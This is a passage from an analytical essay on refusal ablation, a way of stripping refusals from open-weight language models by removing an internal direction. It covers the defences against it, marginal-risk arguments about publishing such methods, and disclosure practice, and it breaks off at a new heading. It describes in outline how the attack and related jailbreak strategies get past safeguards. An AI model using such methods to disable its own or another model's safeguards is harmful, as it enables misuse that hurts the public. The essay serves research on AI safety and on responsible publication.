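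ReFAT is also some of the best evidence that interpretability can be useful in engineering. R2D2, an older method of adversarial training, has to search for a damaging prompt and runs the model over 2,500 times per training step. Yu and colleagues needed an average of one and a half runs because they already knew which direction to remove. On Llama 3, their model resisted the main prompt attacks better than the R2D2 model. Two other methods did slightly better than ReFAT against one of the automatic attacks, but they used several times as much computation.

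Developers can use the same kind of edit to make models refuse fewer harmless requests. Muhamed and colleagues found and removed a direction associated with mistaken refusals, which raised the share of harmless requests their protected model answered from 91.6 to 99.2 per cent. Such edits need care, because an earlier technique of this type also removed most of the proper refusals in Truong's tests.

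The number of papers that build on the finding is a poor measure of what defenders gained, because follow-up work helps attackers too. Nanda counts the paper's influence on research as its main benefit, and researchers have since mapped other directions connected with refusal and tested how refusals work across languages. But alongside the defences, Brugere and colleagues list six later attacks from the same family, some of which remove refusals that the original method leaves behind. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated attack they built to test their own defence is stronger than the existing ones.

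The finding also gave defenders a test that is easy to run. Without it, the researchers who built TAR and SEAM might have kept believing that a safeguard which survives fine-tuning is safe from simpler edits. Nobody ran that test systematically for two years, which suggests that defenders were slower to use the result than the hobbyists who had 500 ablated models online within three months.

### Whether developers have adopted any of it

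It is unclear whether any major developer has released an open model with one of these defences. All four ReFAT researchers had ties to Meta, which makes the Llama models, so researchers at the company knew about the problem and had a possible defence by September 2024. Their paper reports experiments on finished models and does not mention plans to use the method in a new one. INSEP comes from the AI research group at the bank J.P. Morgan. Both papers show that companies study the finding, but not that they use it in products.

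Developers rarely describe all of their safety training, so one of them could have adopted such a defence without saying so. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 came out in 2025, several months after Yu and colleagues published ReFAT. Ablation still succeeded on 90.7 per cent of harmful requests to Qwen3 8B in tests by Muhamed and colleagues, and on 93 per cent with Gemma 3 1B when Kuo and colleagues counted the best of many attempts. Whatever Alibaba and Google did to protect these models did not stop refusal ablation, but the tests do not show what developers have done with their newest models.

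Developers have understandable reasons not to adopt these defences. Several of them make a model refuse more harmless requests or answer less well, which customers would notice. The model would resist one attack, but an afternoon of fine-tuning would still remove its refusals. INSEP and the decoys have smaller drawbacks, but both appeared only in the autumn of 2026, so developers have had little time to try them.

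## Whether "it is already possible" can justify each later release

Ablation still removes refusals from most open models, and people keep publishing new removal methods. Each new author can argue, as Arditi and colleagues did in 2024, that people could already do this by other means. Even if that is true every time, the releases together could lead to a result that nobody would have accepted at the start.

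### Ten small steps

In an invented example, removing a model's refusals costs $200, and ten authors in turn publish methods that each halve the cost. The first brings it down to $100, the second to $50 and the fifth to $6.25. The tenth saves only about 20 cents, but it brings the cost down to about 20 cents, roughly a thousandth of the original. Each author truthfully reports a modest saving over the method before, so none has had to defend anything larger than a halving.

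Cost is only a stand-in for harm, so suppose also that 1,000 people misuse uncensored models at the start and that each release adds 10 per cent to their number. After ten releases there are:

1,000 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2,594 people

The first release adds 100 people and the tenth adds about 236, although each is a 10 per cent increase on the number before it. If each release is judged against what is already possible at the time, the same percentage allows more harm each time.

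Real methods have followed a similar course, from fine-tuning in 2023 to ablation in 2024 and the automatic ablation program in late 2025. The program made nothing new possible, so its developer could have reused the 2024 argument almost word for word, even though many more people began making uncensored models after its release.

### Criticism of the moving baseline

Most of the published criticism is about companies that release models, but it also applies to methods, which are as hard to withdraw once published as open-weight models. In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues warned that the risks from successive open-weight releases can add up to a substantial total even if each release looks acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that developers should not judge an open release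 by comparing it with their previous one, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. It calls such comparisons "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines that developers tend to mix up. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models available, so it rises whenever someone releases a riskier one.

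Several companies have written a moving baseline into their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage the risks of their most capable models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with such a framework referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI had a similar provision, but committed to staying more protective than the rival.

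Williams and colleagues think standards could fall in two ways. One careless company could set the baseline for everyone, or many companies could each add a little risk without anybody noticing the total. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also warns that companies could collectively weaken their standards. Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its precautions because a competitor had caused more deaths.

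A moving baseline can also work well. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). As trains get safer, that rule becomes stricter. For refusal removal, the state of the art is the most effective attack, so the same rule becomes looser as attacks improve.

A new method can add risk even if what it does was already possible. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which another dangerous model would not increase misuse. Bad actors would have to know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Methods for removing refusals often don't meet these conditions. Arditi and colleagues missed an earlier demonstration even though they had read the paper it came with. Fine-tuning requires training data that ablation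 does not. Makers of uncensored models have produced some of the most compliant ones by using both methods.

### Releases that excuse one another

A separate problem arises when a single contribution really does make no difference. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can correctly say that the worker would have developed the cancer anyway. If that were a good excuse, nobody would be responsible for the death. Courts in some jurisdictions would instead hold every operator liable.

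*marginal risk is bs*, a post on LessWrong, objects to making marginal risk an official concept because it can justify risks that nobody should take. It estimates that, with three to ten leading AI developers, each should naively account for between a third and a tenth of the total risk. A commenter disagreed, with an example of three developers whose independent risks are 80 per cent each. If these are risks of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one developer causes it is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. With only two developers, it would be 96 per cent. Because the other two already make disaster so likely, each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, although any one of them alone would be intolerably dangerous.

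The first publication can make a difference even if later ones do not. But its author can say that someone else was about to publish, and later authors can say that someone already has, so every author has an excuse. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to ask what decision one would want the whole field to make avoids this problem, because applying it means judging the excuse as a rule for all authors.

### The case against a fixed baseline

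Judging every release against what was public at an earlier date would condemn a lot of harmless work. Suppose a lecturer in 2026 explains refusal ablation to a class with slides based on the 2024 paper. Compared with what was public in March 2024, the slides contain a complete new attack, but they add nothing to what the students could find in a few minutes. The same baseline would also count against replications, surveys and papers on defences, which have to describe the attack.

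Companies make a commercial version of this objection. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, acknowledges that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep", but adds that a fixed one could put developers at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind argued that some precautions do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. Similarly, a researcher who withholds a method when several equivalent ones are public gives up the scientific benefit and protects hardly anyone.

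"It is already possible" is a good defense of a release that only repeats earlier work, since any number of such releases adds nothing in total. It doesn't work when each release adds a little, because the additions accumulate, and authors can't easily tell which kind of release theirs is. Arditi and colleagues changed their answer to that question between April and June 2024.

A small technical improvement may also be harmless. In the invented example, few people would have been waiting for the price to drop from 39 cents to 20 cents, so the tenth release might attract fewer new users than the first.

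Biosecurity offers a partial precedent for the "already possible" argument. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may regard the added risk from one more as fairly low, whereas a new pathogen would raise greater concern. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, while someone who publishes a way to remove refusals usually decides alone that it adds little risk.

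### A release in November 2026

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) applied the argument to a set of edited models. Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, studied whether newer open models resist the removal of refusals better than older ones. He made 46 edited versions of ten models, and his ethics statement explains which ones he released.

Anyone can download 36 of the 46 edited versions. Other people had already published uncensored copies of the same original models, so Young argues that "comparable models are already available, not that they are equally effective". This claim is careful, but it doesn't address how good the existing copies are. He tested other people's copies of five of the original models. For four others, including one whose edited versions he withheld, he checked only that such copies existed.

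He also gives two benefits of releasing the models and not only the records of how he made them. Other researchers can repeat his tests on the same weights, which they might not otherwise have, since rebuilding a model from its recorded settings does not always reproduce it exactly. They can also use the edited models as fixed targets for testing defences and detectors. He kept the models' answers to harmful requests private.

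Young found no public uncensored copy of OLMo-2-32B, an older model from the Allen Institute for AI. He released his five versions anyway, behind a gate that approves every request automatically. Users need a Hugging Face account and must share their contact details with him. Young acknowledges that the gate records who obtains the weights without restricting access.

He withheld all five versions of Google's Gemma-2-27B. Google's terms forbid attempts to get around safety filters, so he could not say he was allowed to distribute them.

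Young kept models private because of their licences, which have little to do with how much risk a release adds. He withheld his versions of Gemma-2-27B, though uncensored copies were already public and his would have added little risk. Anyone with an account can download his versions of OLMo-2-32B, which probably added more risk because he knew of no other uncensored copies. Marginal-risk reasoning would have favoured releasing the Gemma versions and withholding the OLMo ones.

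Young could defend the OLMo release by pointing out that uncensored copies of the model's successor, Olmo-3.1-32B, were already public, and that someone looking for harmful answers has little reason to prefer the older model. That would be a reasonable argument, but it concerns what uncensored models can do in general, while the ethics statement considers only whether uncensored copies of each particular model exist.

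Young's case also shows how one release becomes part of the baseline for another. In 2024 the baseline was fine-tuning, which did not depend on the work of Arditi and colleagues. By November 2026 it included thousands of models that people had made with ablation, so his argument partly depends on the consequences of the earlier publication. The next person to edit OLMo-2-32B will find five uncensored versions on Hugging Face and can cite them as proof that comparable models are available.

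### When the 2024 argument would no longer hold

Arditi and colleagues based their argument on the open models of 2024. That argument would weaken or fail if open models became able to do serious harm, if a safeguard survived fine-tuning but not ablation, or if developers stopped publishing base models.

OpenAI has already released gpt-oss without a base model. The argument still holds there, but only because fine-tuning works.

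Fine-tuning remains difficult to block. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) discusses "unlearning", which tries to suppress harmful knowledge in a trained model. Other researchers reversed it by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that removing harmful material from the data before training can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove useful abilities.

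Filtering the data would not make ablation more dangerous, however. Ablation can stop a model from withholding what it knows, but it can't teach the model anything. An attacker who wanted the missing knowledge would have to supply it, for instance by fine-tuning. The 2024 argument would fail if a safeguard blocked fine-tuning but left the refusal direction open to ablation. The defences that Kuo and colleagues got past with ablation suggest this could happen, but none of them has yet made fine-tuning reliably fail, so ablation is still mostly an easier way to do something already possible.

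The weakest premise is now that models can do only limited harm. In 2024 the paper could cite evidence that language models gave little help with biological attacks. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help someone create biological weapons.

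Those models were closed, but open models are not far behind. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. They also cite an index of 39 benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI, which showed a lag of about a year. The gap had narrowed since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that performed about as well as OpenAI's closed o1 on a number of benchmarks.

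If the gap between open and closed models has not widened since, the best open models of late 2026 are about as capable as closed models from late 2025. They have therefore probably caught up in general ability with the models that prompted the extra safeguards. An uncensored copy on a private computer also has none of the filters and monitoring that a company can add.

This doesn't establish that such a copy could help someone build a weapon. The companies' tests failed to rule out the danger, which is weaker than showing that it exists. General benchmarks also don't measure skill in biology, and a developer may have filtered the relevant training data. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might and reported that the resulting versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. But that result applies only to gpt-oss, so someone who publishes a new removal method today needs comparable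 evidence about the best current open models and can't rely on the reassurance from 2024.

Releasing the method can become much harder to justify as models become more capable, even if each release adds only a few people who misuse them. Suppose a release adds five such people. If each does one unit of harm, the release adds five units. If a more capable model lets each do 100 times as much harm, the same five people add 500.

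### Choosing a baseline

The baseline would stop moving if it were fixed at a date, such as 26 April 2024, the day before the first post on refusal ablation. Anyone can check what was public on that day. But the comparison gets worse over time, because fine-tuning has become cheaper since then for reasons unrelated to ablation, and an author publishing in 2026 would get the blame for that too.

Another possible baseline is a world without the whole line of work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this kind of baseline for language models. It first estimates how much risk there would be if nobody used such models, drawing on historical rates, past cases and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. For refusal ablation, the imagined world would still have fine-tuning, and fine-tuning would still get cheaper, but nobody would have published a way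 to remove refusals by editing internal directions. This comparison counts only the effects of the line of work itself. But nobody can observe that world, and the answer depends heavily on how soon someone else would have found the method.

Older industries often set an absolute limit on risk instead, and an operator can't justify exceeding it by pointing to a competitor. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

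Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest how a developer might set a limit on risk. In one of their examples, the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. This limits only the increase from each system, so ten systems could each stay below the threshold and together go far beyond it. To prevent this, a limit has to cover the total risk. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, explains that society accepts the risk from all companies collectively.

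The total is hard to measure, though, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. An absolute limit can also treat authors unequally. Suppose the limit in the invented example is that removing refusals must never cost less than $10. The fourth release lowers the cost to $12.50 and passes. The fifth lowers it to $6.25 and fails, although its author did the same thing as the previous four.

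The table shows how the tenth author would fare under each baseline, assuming the cost would have fallen to $5 without any of the ten releases.

| Baseline | Comparison for the tenth release | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The previous release | 39 cents before, 20 cents after | Looks negligible |
| A date before the first release | $200 before, 20 cents after | Looks very large, but includes nine other authors' work and unrelated changes |
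| A world without the ten releases | $5 without them, 20 cents with them | Shows what the ten releases did together, if the $5 estimate is right |
| An absolute limit of $10 | 20 cents | Over the limit, as every release since the fifth has been |

An author needs to compare a new release with the previous one, to see what it adds, and with a fixed point, to see how much all the releases have added together. If the new release adds nothing, the total is no reason to withhold it. But if it adds a little to a total that is already worrying, "already possible" is not enough, and the author has to show that the benefits justify the addition.

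*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Researchers can easily state their baseline, but they can do little about the combined risk on their own, since no author controls what the others publish. An organization that sees many releases, such as a conference, a hosting site or a regulator, is better placed to track the total risk.

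## Deciding what to release, when and to whom

No single author can track the total risk, but each one decides what to release. An author can publish a claim without the full method, or the method without working code. They can also delay any part, share it with selected people first, or hold it back until they have warned the affected developers.

### Which parts the scientific claim needed

Arditi and colleagues released most of their work at once. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they explained how to find the refusal direction, how to remove it while a model runs, and how to remove it permanently by editing the weights. They also linked to a demonstration notebook, a web page of code that readers can run step by step. They released the code for the full experiments in June with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

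| Part | What the researchers did | Did the scientific claim need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that one direction controls refusal | Published it in April | Yes |
| How to find the direction and remove it in a running model | Published it in April | Yes |
| How to make the removal permanent | Published it in April | No |
| Demonstration notebook | Published it in April | No, but it made checking quick |
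| Code for the experiments | Published it in June | Only for checking the exact figures |
| Edited models | Offered none in the April post, later sent theirs to Volkov | No |
| Notice to developers | Mentioned none | No |

The researchers claimed that adding the direction causes refusals and that removing it stops them. The first finding is harmless, but they thought earlier work already implied it. The second was new, and it is also the part an attacker wants. Specialists already know the usual ways of finding such directions, so once they hear that subtracting a single direction stops refusals, they know most of the method. The researchers could not have published their main result and kept the attack secret.

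The researchers could have left out the permanent edit to the weights. Subtracting the refusal direction while the model runs is enough to test whether it controls refusal, and editing the weights has the same effect, so the edit adds nothing to the test. It does give users an ordinary model file, which one person can upload and thousands can run without knowing how it was made. Some readers would soon have worked out the edit themselves, since it takes only a few lines of algebra. But it was not obvious to everyone, as one reader who had worked on the same problem counted it among the post's new contributions.

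The notebook had scientific value. Claims about what happens inside a network are easy to get wrong, and a commenter on the April post said the result did nothing to reduce his suspicion that such techniques were "fake". Working code is a good answer to that doubt. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post on cryptography, makes the same point about attacks on codes. If an attack recovers secret keys within hours, its discoverers can release the program and anyone can check that it works, whereas a subtle speed-up may need experts to verify it. Refusal ablation is also easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether the model still refuses.

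However, other researchers had the most need to check the result, and they could have asked for the code. The team also described the June paper as an "existence proof". They wanted to show that a refusal direction exists, and had not tried to find the best way of extracting it. For that purpose, their method had to be correct and repeatable, but not convenient.

### Whether withholding the code would have mattered

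Nanda attributed part of the demand for ablation to libraries and tutorials that other people wrote. If that is right, the researchers' own code was only one of several things that made the method easy to use, and they did not control the rest.

Judging by the dates, the June code probably made little difference. The ablated copy of Llama 3 70B that Volkov mentions appeared at about 8 May 2024, eleven days after the April post and almost six weeks before the paper. Its maker may have used the notebook but can't have waited for the experimental code.

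The notebook is harder to judge because it came out with the method, so nobody can observe how quickly hobbyists would have managed without it. Some readers could certainly write their own code. Soon after the post appeared, one adapted the method to Llama 3 with a general interpretability library and shared the result in the comments. Without the notebook, someone like that might have needed a few more days or weeks. Less experienced readers would then have copied that version, much as the makers of later ablated models relied on a handful of scripts.

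When the reader mentioned that the library had no way to save an edited model, one of the researchers pointed out a standard method. Such help is normal courtesy among programmers, and the answer was easy to find elsewhere. But technical support is part of a release too, so an author who decides not to publish a convenient tool should probably not help strangers build one in the comments.

Withholding the notebook would probably have delayed easier access by a few weeks. That would have done little to help defenders, since the first defence against ablation was still five months away.

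Convenience can still matter a lot, as it did with the automatic program of late 2025. The developer's decision to publish it probably affected uptake more than the researchers' decision to publish a notebook. The effect of withholding code depends on how much work the code saves and how soon someone else would write it.

The release decision also depends on who the likely users are. Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings AI companies together with academics and civil society groups, advises researchers to consider each component of their work separately. Its example is that code for training a model on one graphics processor has much less potential for misuse than code that scales to hundreds. This makes sense if the concern is a well-equipped group building a powerful system. But hobbyists with little computing power gained most from refusal ablation, so code that ran on modest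 hardware was more consequential.

### What other researchers held back

Lermen and colleagues, who removed the refusals from Llama 2 by fine-tuning in 2023, faced nearly the same decision and released much less. They kept the altered weights private and secured them against theft to guard against misuse of that model. Because someone might also repeat their work and misuse the resulting model, they withheld their training data and exact methods. They still named the general technique, reported the cost and the refusal rates, printed some of the model's harmful answers, and offered their test questions on request.

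This did little to reduce the scientific value of their work. Their main point was that developers should assess the risks of fine-tuning before releasing a model's weights, and developers can do this without downloading an uncensored model. The same goes for Gade and colleagues, who included all three of these researchers. The small budget and the measured result are what persuade a reader that safeguards fail once weights are public.

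Withholding the data and methods probably did not protect anyone for long, since other researchers published code for a similar attack and an uncensored Llama 2 was already circulating by November 2023. Lermen and colleagues could not prevent this by withholding their work, but they could reasonably say that they had not contributed to it.

The researchers who used fine-tuning had something useful to withhold, since preparing the data was the expensive part. Ablation has no comparably scarce ingredient, so Arditi and colleagues could only have made the method less convenient to use by withholding material.

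Attacks that work through the prompt are easier to split into parts to publish and parts to withhold. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how well closed models hold up over long conversations, names the general strategies that got past their safeguards, such as presenting a request as academic work. It leaves out the exact wording, on the grounds that precise templates could help attackers "without commensurate research benefit". Researchers can ask for the full material. Other readers learn what kind of weakness exists but still have to do some work to exploit it. A general description of refusal ablation would have left them much less to do.

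### When it helps to warn the developer first

In computer security, researchers who find a flaw customarily give the software maker time to fix it before they publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. It has worked for closed AI models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes a way to extract part of a closed model through the interface customers use. The researchers worked with the affected companies to put protections in place before publication, and sent advance copies to other companies that might be vulnerable. Another group had found the same weakness around the same time, so the companies needed to act whether or not this paper appeared.

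*No, of Course I Can!* (2025) describes a weakness in the fine-tuning of models that stay on the companies' servers. The researchers reported it to OpenAI on 17 January 2025 and filed a formal security report six days later. OpenAI acknowledged the weakness and paid them a reward on 21 February. Both OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they understood the problem and gave permission to publish.

Advance notice can also lead companies to block the published examples without fixing the underlying weakness. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced an automatic search for strings of text that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. The researchers told the companies behind the closed models before publishing and expected the printed examples to stop working as a result, but they did not know whether anyone could solve the underlying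 problem. They published in full anyway because the technique was simple, similar ones had already appeared, any dedicated team could have found it, and handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread. Arditi and colleagues gave similar reasons nine months later.

Giving a developer notice of a flaw is most useful when one fix reaches everyone. When a company blocks an attack on a closed model from its own servers, nobody can use that attack any more. People who have downloaded an open model can keep the old version after the developer publishes a repaired one. If a million people have downloaded the model and 99 per cent of them install the repaired version, 10,000 will keep the old one, and if ten of the million want harmful answers, those ten will be among them.

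According to Partnership on AI, the main difficulty in applying coordinated disclosure to AI is often that nobody knows whom to tell. If someone finds a way to make convincing fake videos, for example, no company is responsible for fixing people's inability to recognize them. With refusal ablation, the developers of the affected models were easy to identify, but they had no fix to release.

Advance warning could still have done some good. A developer with an unreleased model could have tried the method on it and considered the result when deciding whether to publish the weights. Meta released Llama 3 nine days before the April post, so a month's notice would have reached Meta in time to affect that decision, though not in time to build a defence. Hugging Face, which would host most of the edited models, could also have used a warning to decide how to label or restrict them.

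A warning takes an email and a few weeks. Its likely benefit here was small, but the researchers had no obvious reason to skip it.

### Keeping a method secret while people replace what it breaks

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

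During this silence, organisations can switch to newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Most want to switch because the flaw puts their own data at risk. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Secrecy gives organisations time to switch, and it becomes less necessary as more systems move.

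The companies can also make rediscovery somewhat harder. They say they are strengthening safeguards to stop customers from using their models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests others could too, and according to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

Anthropic had made a different choice in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of two attacks found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them exposed nobody. In December the weaknesses were in cryptography that people rely on, and the company kept the methods private.

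Like the December case, refusal ablation affected models in use. But users had nothing to switch to, and those who wanted uncensored answers would not have switched anyway. Waiting to publish until users were safe would have meant waiting indefinitely. The method was also much harder to keep secret, because it worked on released models and required only a graphics card and an idea that several groups were already pursuing.

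Partial disclosure can itself do harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings about the encryption flaws had rattled markets. People knew that something was wrong but could not check what. If Arditi and colleagues had announced that they could switch off refusals in 13 popular models but withheld the method, they would have caused far less alarm. However, they might have encouraged people to look for the method by revealing that it existed and required few resources.

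### The norms that researchers could turn to

Interpretability researchers had debated publication a year before the April post. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, asked whether such research might speed up general AI progress more than it improves safety. An insight into how networks work could lead to a more efficient design or help engineers test changes faster. They recommended circulating work that carried this risk among a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely.

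They ranked four ways of publishing from smallest audience to largest: a private document, a post on LessWrong or its sister site the Alignment Forum, a preprint, and a conference paper. They advised caution by default because nobody can take back a publication. They also thought that a few findings account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so publishing five minor results without trouble reveals little about the risk of publishing a major one.

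Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, was more willing to restrict access. He wanted researchers to keep their work closed if it might significantly advance AI capabilities, and to share it freely within a network of people who had promised not to use it to advance them. He supported interpretability research and acknowledged that secrecy would slow it down. He mainly wanted to keep people talking about this trade-off.

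Neither post treats attacks on a model's safeguards as a reason to withhold work. Besides faster progress, Hobbhahn and Chan list three lesser harms: developers might train models to pass the tests that researchers use to detect deception, excitement about AI might grow, and future AI systems might read about how people examine them. Stephen Casper, one of several researchers whose opinions they included, comes closest to warning about misuse. He wrote that hazardous research carries risks of "misuse and copycatting", and that it may often be better not to do work that is too risky to publish.

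A researcher following the guidance from that debate would therefore have published the refusal project widely, but for the wrong reasons. Hobbhahn and Chan considered it very low-risk to report another circuit, which is what the team set out to find, and the refusal direction did not make models more capable. Their ranking of audiences also works poorly for attacks. They preferred LessWrong to a machine-learning conference because more of its readers care about safety. But it takes only a few readers to turn an attack into a tool, and a forum post with a notebook is more useful to them than a conference paper.

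Nanda was among the researchers they consulted. He wanted interpretability to be a large and open field and thought newcomers worried too much about publishing. He also thought that researchers should probably avoid a project altogether if publishing its results could itself do damage, and suggested asking whether a result would directly help someone trying to make AI more capable. A year later he supervised a project where it would have been more useful to ask whether the result would directly help someone trying to misuse a model.

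In its guidance, Partnership on AI asks researchers to consider who might want to misuse their work, whether those people have the skill and computing power, and how soon another group would make the same discovery. It also asks researchers to imagine regretting the publication a year later and to say what went wrong. Arditi and colleagues could have answered that hobbyists had turned the method into a popular tool, which is roughly what Nanda later reported in a comment.

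The guidance also gives researchers several options for timing. They can wait until protections are ready, release the work in stages and watch how people use each one, announce a date in advance, or hold the work back until some event makes release sensible, such as another group coming close to the same result. Waiting for protections made little sense for ablation, because nobody knew when or whether they would come. A staged release was more promising, because the researchers could have used the seven weeks between the April post and the June paper to watch what people did with the method before deciding on the notebook.

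Researchers who delay publication also risk losing credit. Partnership on AI suggests publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the paper that reveals nothing about its contents. Researchers can later use it to prove that the paper existed when the hash was published. This would have been useful here, since a dispute over priority broke out within a day or so of the post.

Conference rules apply when authors submit a paper, which is too late to do much about what they have already posted on a forum. NeurIPS began asking authors to consider the broader effects of their research, good and bad, and the ethics paragraph in the June paper is the kind of discussion such a rule encourages. But by the time the paper appeared at NeurIPS, the method had been public for months and hobbyists had uploaded hundreds of ablated models.

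More recent papers differ on when to notify developers. *ADVERSA* explains that nobody notified the companies because the jailbreaks involved no new technical weakness. By that standard, Arditi and colleagues should have told the developers, since they presented their method as new. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, encourages researchers to contact model providers before publishing, particularly if an attack also works on closed models in use. That recommendation applies less strongly to ablation, which requires access to the weights. The survey found that some researchers release code openly, some delay it and some explain how they handled disclosure. It doesn't favour any of these practices but says the field would benefit from a more uniform norm.

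### The case for publishing everything

Many researchers would object that this caution does more harm than good. Although Partnership on AI is interested in restricted release, it thinks publishing as openly as possible is probably the responsible course in most cases. Outside criticism catches errors, and a group that shares its work only with allies may come to believe things that outsiders would have questioned. Openness matters even more for high-stakes research, because it lets others look for ways to reduce the harm.

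The people who will make good use of a result are hard to identify in advance. One of the strongest defences came from the AI research group at J.P. Morgan. If Arditi and colleagues had sent their method in confidence to a few safety researchers and model developers in 2024, they probably would not have included a bank. Any process for vetting recipients would also favour those who already have connections.

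Such a process might also have excluded the researchers. The June paper listed no institutional affiliation for Arditi, and the project began in a programme for newcomers. He could build on earlier work about directions in language models because it was public. Nanda reported that the refusal paper had more than 400 citations, the most of any paper he had supervised in the MATS programme. He also reported that many readers first learned from it that a concept often corresponds to a single direction.

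Working code also improves when people use it. In the 2023 debate, one commenter compared interpretability tools to early cars, which became good through thousands of small changes by many people. The commenter argued that those who favour secrecy expect progress to come from a few brilliant insights. On this view, a notebook that a student can run in an afternoon contributes to the science.

Secrecy can serve selfish ends, too. Partnership on AI warns that a company might present a restrictive policy as responsible when its real purpose is to protect intellectual property. A developer might also prefer that nobody demonstrate how easily its safeguards can be removed, because public evidence makes it harder to tell customers and regulators that the safeguards will keep working.

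These arguments are strongest for publishing the claim and the method, because reviewers, rival research groups and builders of defences all needed to know exactly what the researchers had done. The arguments are weaker for releasing the notebook and the permanent edit, because most of the benefits would have remained if researchers had received working code on request or a few months later. Students and outsiders would have lost some convenience, as would hobbyists who wanted uncensored models. Nobody can offer that convenience only to students and outsiders, so the choice depends on how many people are in each group and what they would do.

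The companies in the December case made a similar distinction. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They agreed with her but still kept their methods private. Her argument is about whether to do the research and doesn't settle how much of it to release.

### A procedure, applied to April 2024

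An author can work through these choices in a fixed order. The answers below use only what Arditi and colleagues knew, or could have learned in a few days, before posting.

1. State the scientific claim in a sentence and list the parts that a specialist would need to check it. The claim was that one direction controls refusal in many chat models. Checking it required the method for finding the direction and removing it in a running model, along with the test results.

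2. For every other part, name the people who would gain something from it that they could not easily get elsewhere. The permanent edit and the notebook would mainly help people who could program a little but had no data or patience for fine-tuning. The researchers did not know how many such people there were, and could have asked a few makers of uncensored models.

3. Find out who could fix the problem, and which copies the fix would reach. Developers could do nothing about models that people had already downloaded. They could test unreleased ones, which justified a few weeks' notice but no long embargo.

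4. Estimate how long the method would stay secret. The team had posted an early version of the attack in December 2023, and other groups were studying refusal in similar ways. A reasonable guess was a few months, so withholding the finding altogether would have delayed the science without preventing the attack.

5. Release the parts that the claim needs, in a form that specialists can use, and hold back whatever mainly adds convenience. In April that meant publishing the claim, the method and the results. Researchers who wanted to check them could have received code on request. The notebook and the permanent edit could have waited, and there was no need to share edited models publicly.

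6. Set a date for reconsidering, and decide beforehand what evidence would change the plan. The June paper was a natural date. If hobbyists had already written good tools by then, holding back the researchers' own code would have protected nobody, and they could have released it. If few people had taken up the method, they would have had a reason to keep sharing the code only on request.

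## Stating how well an open model's safeguards hold

The developer of an open-weight model also has to decide what to say publicly about how well its safeguards hold, because customers and regulators will want to know. They can learn little about deliberate misuse from the most obvious figure, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, because anyone can alter an open model.

### Refusals before and after tampering

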